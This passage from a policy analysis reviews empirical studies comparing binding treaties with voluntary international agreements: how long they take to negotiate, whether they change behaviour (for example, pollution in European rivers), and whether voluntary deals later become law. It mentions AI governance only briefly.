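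Larger samples provide little evidence about legal form itself. *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli, 2011) examined how long governments took to negotiate 168 agreements. It tested whether negotiating time varied with the number of parties, the duration of the agreement and the involvement of international and non-governmental organisations. When an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, talks on security took longer and talks on other subjects took less time. The study did not test legal form, and because its sample included only agreements, it provides little evidence about talks that ended without one.

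In *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) examined a random sample of agreements on various subjects. Those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were otherwise short-term, as Fearon's model predicts. Governments may also give end dates to agreements that were easy to negotiate anyway, so adding an expiry clause would not necessarily halve the length of a given negotiation. Still, a delegation tired of arguing over whether a text should be binding has some reason to offer a shorter-term agreement instead.

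Bradley and colleagues provide the best evidence on why officials choose non-binding texts. They built two databases of American agreements, one with more than 800 joint statements and communiqués and one with more than 2,400 formal non-binding agreements. Agencies had never kept a central record of the formal agreements, so the three scholars requested documents from more than twenty agencies under the Freedom of Information Act and sued the Departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security for more. They also interviewed officials and surveyed experts in other countries.

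Non-binding agreements became more common from 1989, while binding ones declined. President Clinton sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, President George W. Bush about 12 and President Obama about 5. Binding agreements that presidents concluded without the Senate's two-thirds vote also fell, from an average of 257 a year under Clinton to 148 under Obama. John Kerry, then secretary of state, told a congressional committee in 2015 that the nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty because "you can't pass a treaty anymore."

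Some of the recorded growth in non-binding agreements may only reflect missing older records, which are less likely to be digital and which agencies could not always find. The Defense Department identified six thousand documents that might qualify but handed over only several hundred. Still, nearly all the officials interviewed thought their agencies were using more non-binding agreements, and most experts abroad reported the same. In Mexico, about 70 percent of the agreements that reach the foreign ministry for review are non-binding.

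Non-binding agreements save time mostly by avoiding bureaucratic steps. An American agency that wants a binding agreement must get the State Department's approval before negotiating and submit the result afterwards, and the government must then report it to Congress. Many foreign agencies must send a binding agreement up to their government before they can sign it, which an official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said "can take years". However, Bradley and colleagues did not time negotiations, and agency officials choose a binding form when they care more about the other side's compliance. The Environmental Protection Agency mostly signs non-binding agreements because it cannot be sure of its funding. Agencies therefore tend to use non-binding agreements for less important matters, which makes the form look quicker than it would be for difficult ones.

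In *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms*, Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad (2006) compare voluntary and binding arrangements on North Sea pollution, cross-border air pollution and fishing subsidies. They confirm that governments reach ambitious goals more easily in voluntary arrangements, mainly because governments can choose more freely who takes part and which sectors to cover. Avoiding ratification and having fewer worries about the cost of complying were less important.

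This matters for the claim that disputes over form displace rules. If participation makes the difference, dropping the word "binding" will not help much in a forum where every government takes part and can object, as in the autonomous weapons group. A treaty among willing governments, like the landmine ban, also avoids those objections while remaining binding.

Skjærseth and colleagues also found that governments prepare and negotiate binding rules more thoroughly, which makes the rules more likely to change behaviour unless the parties have watered them down. Some of the extra time a treaty takes is therefore useful. For example, if delegates spend a month working out how to measure a discharge, their governments may avoid years of argument over what they promised.

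### Does a voluntary deal change behaviour?

Researchers disagree more about which form works better than about which comes sooner. *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff, 1998) collects fourteen case studies from eight fields, including whaling, the ozone layer and trade in hazardous chemicals. According to *Do Binding Beat Nonbinding Agreements?* (Köppel and Sprinz, 2019), Victor and colleagues argued that voluntary commitments had done more than binding treaties to change the relevant behaviour.

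One possible reason, which Bodansky suggested, is that some governments promise more when the promise is not legally binding. The case studies are detailed, but they cover fields with a good deal of regulatory activity, so a voluntary text might not work where governments had done little before.

Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011), in *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, used two databases of expert judgements converted into numbers. The larger covers 23 regimes, meaning sets of international rules and the bodies that run them. Experts divided these into 92 parts and rated most parts twice, giving 172 ratings. Köppel and Sprinz report that compliance was at best slightly higher with binding rules than with non-binding ones, while non-binding rules did better at solving the problem.

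Every regime in the database rests on a binding agreement, so the comparison is between binding and non-binding rules within treaties. This evidence supports the mixed design of the Paris Agreement better than it supports a standalone declaration. The ratings are also judgements about what would have happened without the regime, which even an expert can only estimate.

Köppel and Sprinz measured pollution directly, rather than relying on expert ratings, in European rivers that flow from one country into another. Upstream governments have little reason to clean up water that their neighbours drink, so these rivers are a hard test for any agreement. The study used biological oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen that microbes use up as they break down sewage and similar waste. All the measuring stations were within five kilometres of a border. The data covered fifteen binding and nine non-binding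 water quality agreements, along with many rivers that had neither.

Water quality improved almost everywhere, so a before-and-after comparison would make any agreement look more effective than it was. The two scholars therefore tested whether a river improved more after its governments signed an agreement than other rivers did over the same years, controlling for wealth, population, trade, democracy, river flow, temperature and European Union membership. Between 1990 and 2007, binding agreements were associated with roughly a quarter less oxygen demand. The estimate for non-binding agreements was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of about ten percent either way. Binding agreements that were also precise and provided for monitoring and dispute settlement did best.

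This is the strongest evidence for legal force among these studies, though it covers only nine voluntary agreements. Only rivers in the Danube basin had a non-binding first agreement, so elsewhere the estimate mostly measures what a voluntary text adds to an existing treaty. Binding agreements still helped when Köppel and Sprinz analysed the Danube and the other rivers separately. But governments chose which kind of agreement to sign, and those that signed treaties may already have been planning to build sewage plants. Control variables cannot fully rule that out.

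Steven Hoffman, a specialist in global health law, and colleagues (2022) reached a less favorable conclusion about treaties in a much larger study, for which they spent ten years collecting quantitative evaluations. According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, they searched eleven databases and found 24,096 records, which they narrowed to 224 studies. Of these, 82 studies covering 53 treaties gave enough detail for the team to combine their results statistically.

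Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The team found no significant effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping or security. Global Strategy Lab's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, the team's summary, adds that enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only design choice that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency did not. The lab advises caution about calls for new treaties outside trade and finance, and considers those without enforcement unlikely to be worth the effort.

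The co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus that treaties with fewer negotiating countries tended to have larger effects, and that evaluators found larger effects when they looked earlier. Poirier suspects that much of the effect comes from the negotiation itself, because officials meet, campaigners join in and newspapers pay attention. According to Hoffman, ratification was associated with much smaller effects and entry into force with none. If legal force changed behaviour, one would expect the effect to grow when a treaty became law.

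On Poirier's reading, a voluntary deal that attracted the same attention might work as well as a treaty. But Hoffman's team did not study voluntary deals, so this is only a guess. There is also another explanation for the timing. Governments often change their laws before they ratify so that they can comply, and in that case the prospect of a binding duty prompted the changes before the treaty took effect.

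"No significant effect" is also a weaker claim than "no effect". An average over 53 treaties can hide a few that worked well, such as the equipment rules for oil tankers. Poirier mentioned that the UN convention on children's rights was associated with more child labour, but this may be because countries with growing problems come under pressure to join.

The discouraging average is compatible with the river study. Two or three neighbours who agree on a measurable pollutant and set up a commission to monitor it resemble the small groups in which Poirier's team found larger effects. Most environmental treaties have far more members, and Koremenos found that environmental agreements include formal punishment provisions much less often than economic ones. But Poirier also said that trade treaties worked with or without enforcement mechanisms, possibly because a country can respond to a broken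 trade promise by withdrawing its own concessions.

Smaller studies in northern Europe suggest that the details of a rule matter at least as much as its legal status. In *Soft Law, Solid Implementation?*, Soltvedt traced how Norway handled six recommendations from the Arctic Council, which critics dismiss because its decisions are not legally binding. The findings challenge the assumption that governments neglect such recommendations, and the study examines how precise wording, monitoring and the involvement of affected groups influenced the outcome. But Norway is wealthy and has competent ministries, so it might carry out almost anything it had agreed to.

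*Internationalization of Protected Areas in Norway and Sweden* found that the two countries responded alike to binding nature conservation rules, but that non-binding norms mainly reinforced what each already favoured, which was traditional conservation in Sweden and use by local communities in Norway. A voluntary deal may therefore change little in countries that dislike its contents, which is where rules on weapons or AI would matter most.

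Skjærseth and colleagues take a middle position. They found that binding rules are usually implemented better, partly because treaties provide for intrusive checks, but that governments can build such checks into voluntary arrangements too. Köppel and Sprinz cite related work by Skjærseth on Norwegian farming, where adding binding rules to voluntary ones did not necessarily help. The Hiroshima code's reporting scheme is weak because nobody verifies the answers, and legal force alone would not fix that.

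### Does a voluntary deal later become law?

Supporters of voluntary deals often present them as a first step toward binding ones. Bradley and colleagues found that some officials use them this way. The antitrust division of the US Department of Justice signs non-binding memoranda with countries it knows less well, such as China, India and Russia. One of its officials described these as "trust-building exercises" that might lead to a binding agreement.

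The division had earlier done the opposite, seeking binding agreements when few countries shared the American approach to competition law and it wanted their help in enforcement. Once that approach had spread, the division grew more cautious about legal duties to assist others and reserved binding agreements for its closest partners. The Defense Department often starts with a binding agreement on matters such as liability and property, then adds non-binding annexes for particular projects. Governments evidently don't always move from voluntary agreements to binding ones.

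The voluntary texts in the count have not become treaties. The tracing instrument is still voluntary after 21 years, the forest instrument after 19 and the cyber norms after 11. The Copenhagen Accord's system of national pledges did carry over into the Paris Agreement, with binding duties to report. Three or four cases are too few to establish a rate. Several supporters of the forest and cyber texts had wanted a treaty all along, so those texts were compromises rather than planned first steps.

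A voluntary deal can also help bring about binding rules without becoming binding itself. Skjærseth and colleagues found that ambitious voluntary arrangements put pressure on reluctant governments in parallel talks on binding rules, but only when the public cared about the problem and governments broadly agreed on the risks and the options. In 1987, for example, ministers from the North Sea states declared that they would cut the nutrients reaching vulnerable waters by about half, and four years later the European Community adopted binding directives on sewage and farm nitrates. Governments agree far less about the risks of advanced AI, so a summit declaration would probably exert less pressure.

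A government can give a voluntary promise legal effect at home. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political commitment that neither side signed. The Obama administration carried out the American part by waiving sanctions under powers Congress had already granted, and the UN Security Council ended its own sanctions by resolution. Majorities in both houses of Congress had voted against the deal but could not stop it. President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and reimposed the American sanctions, again without needing a vote in Congress.
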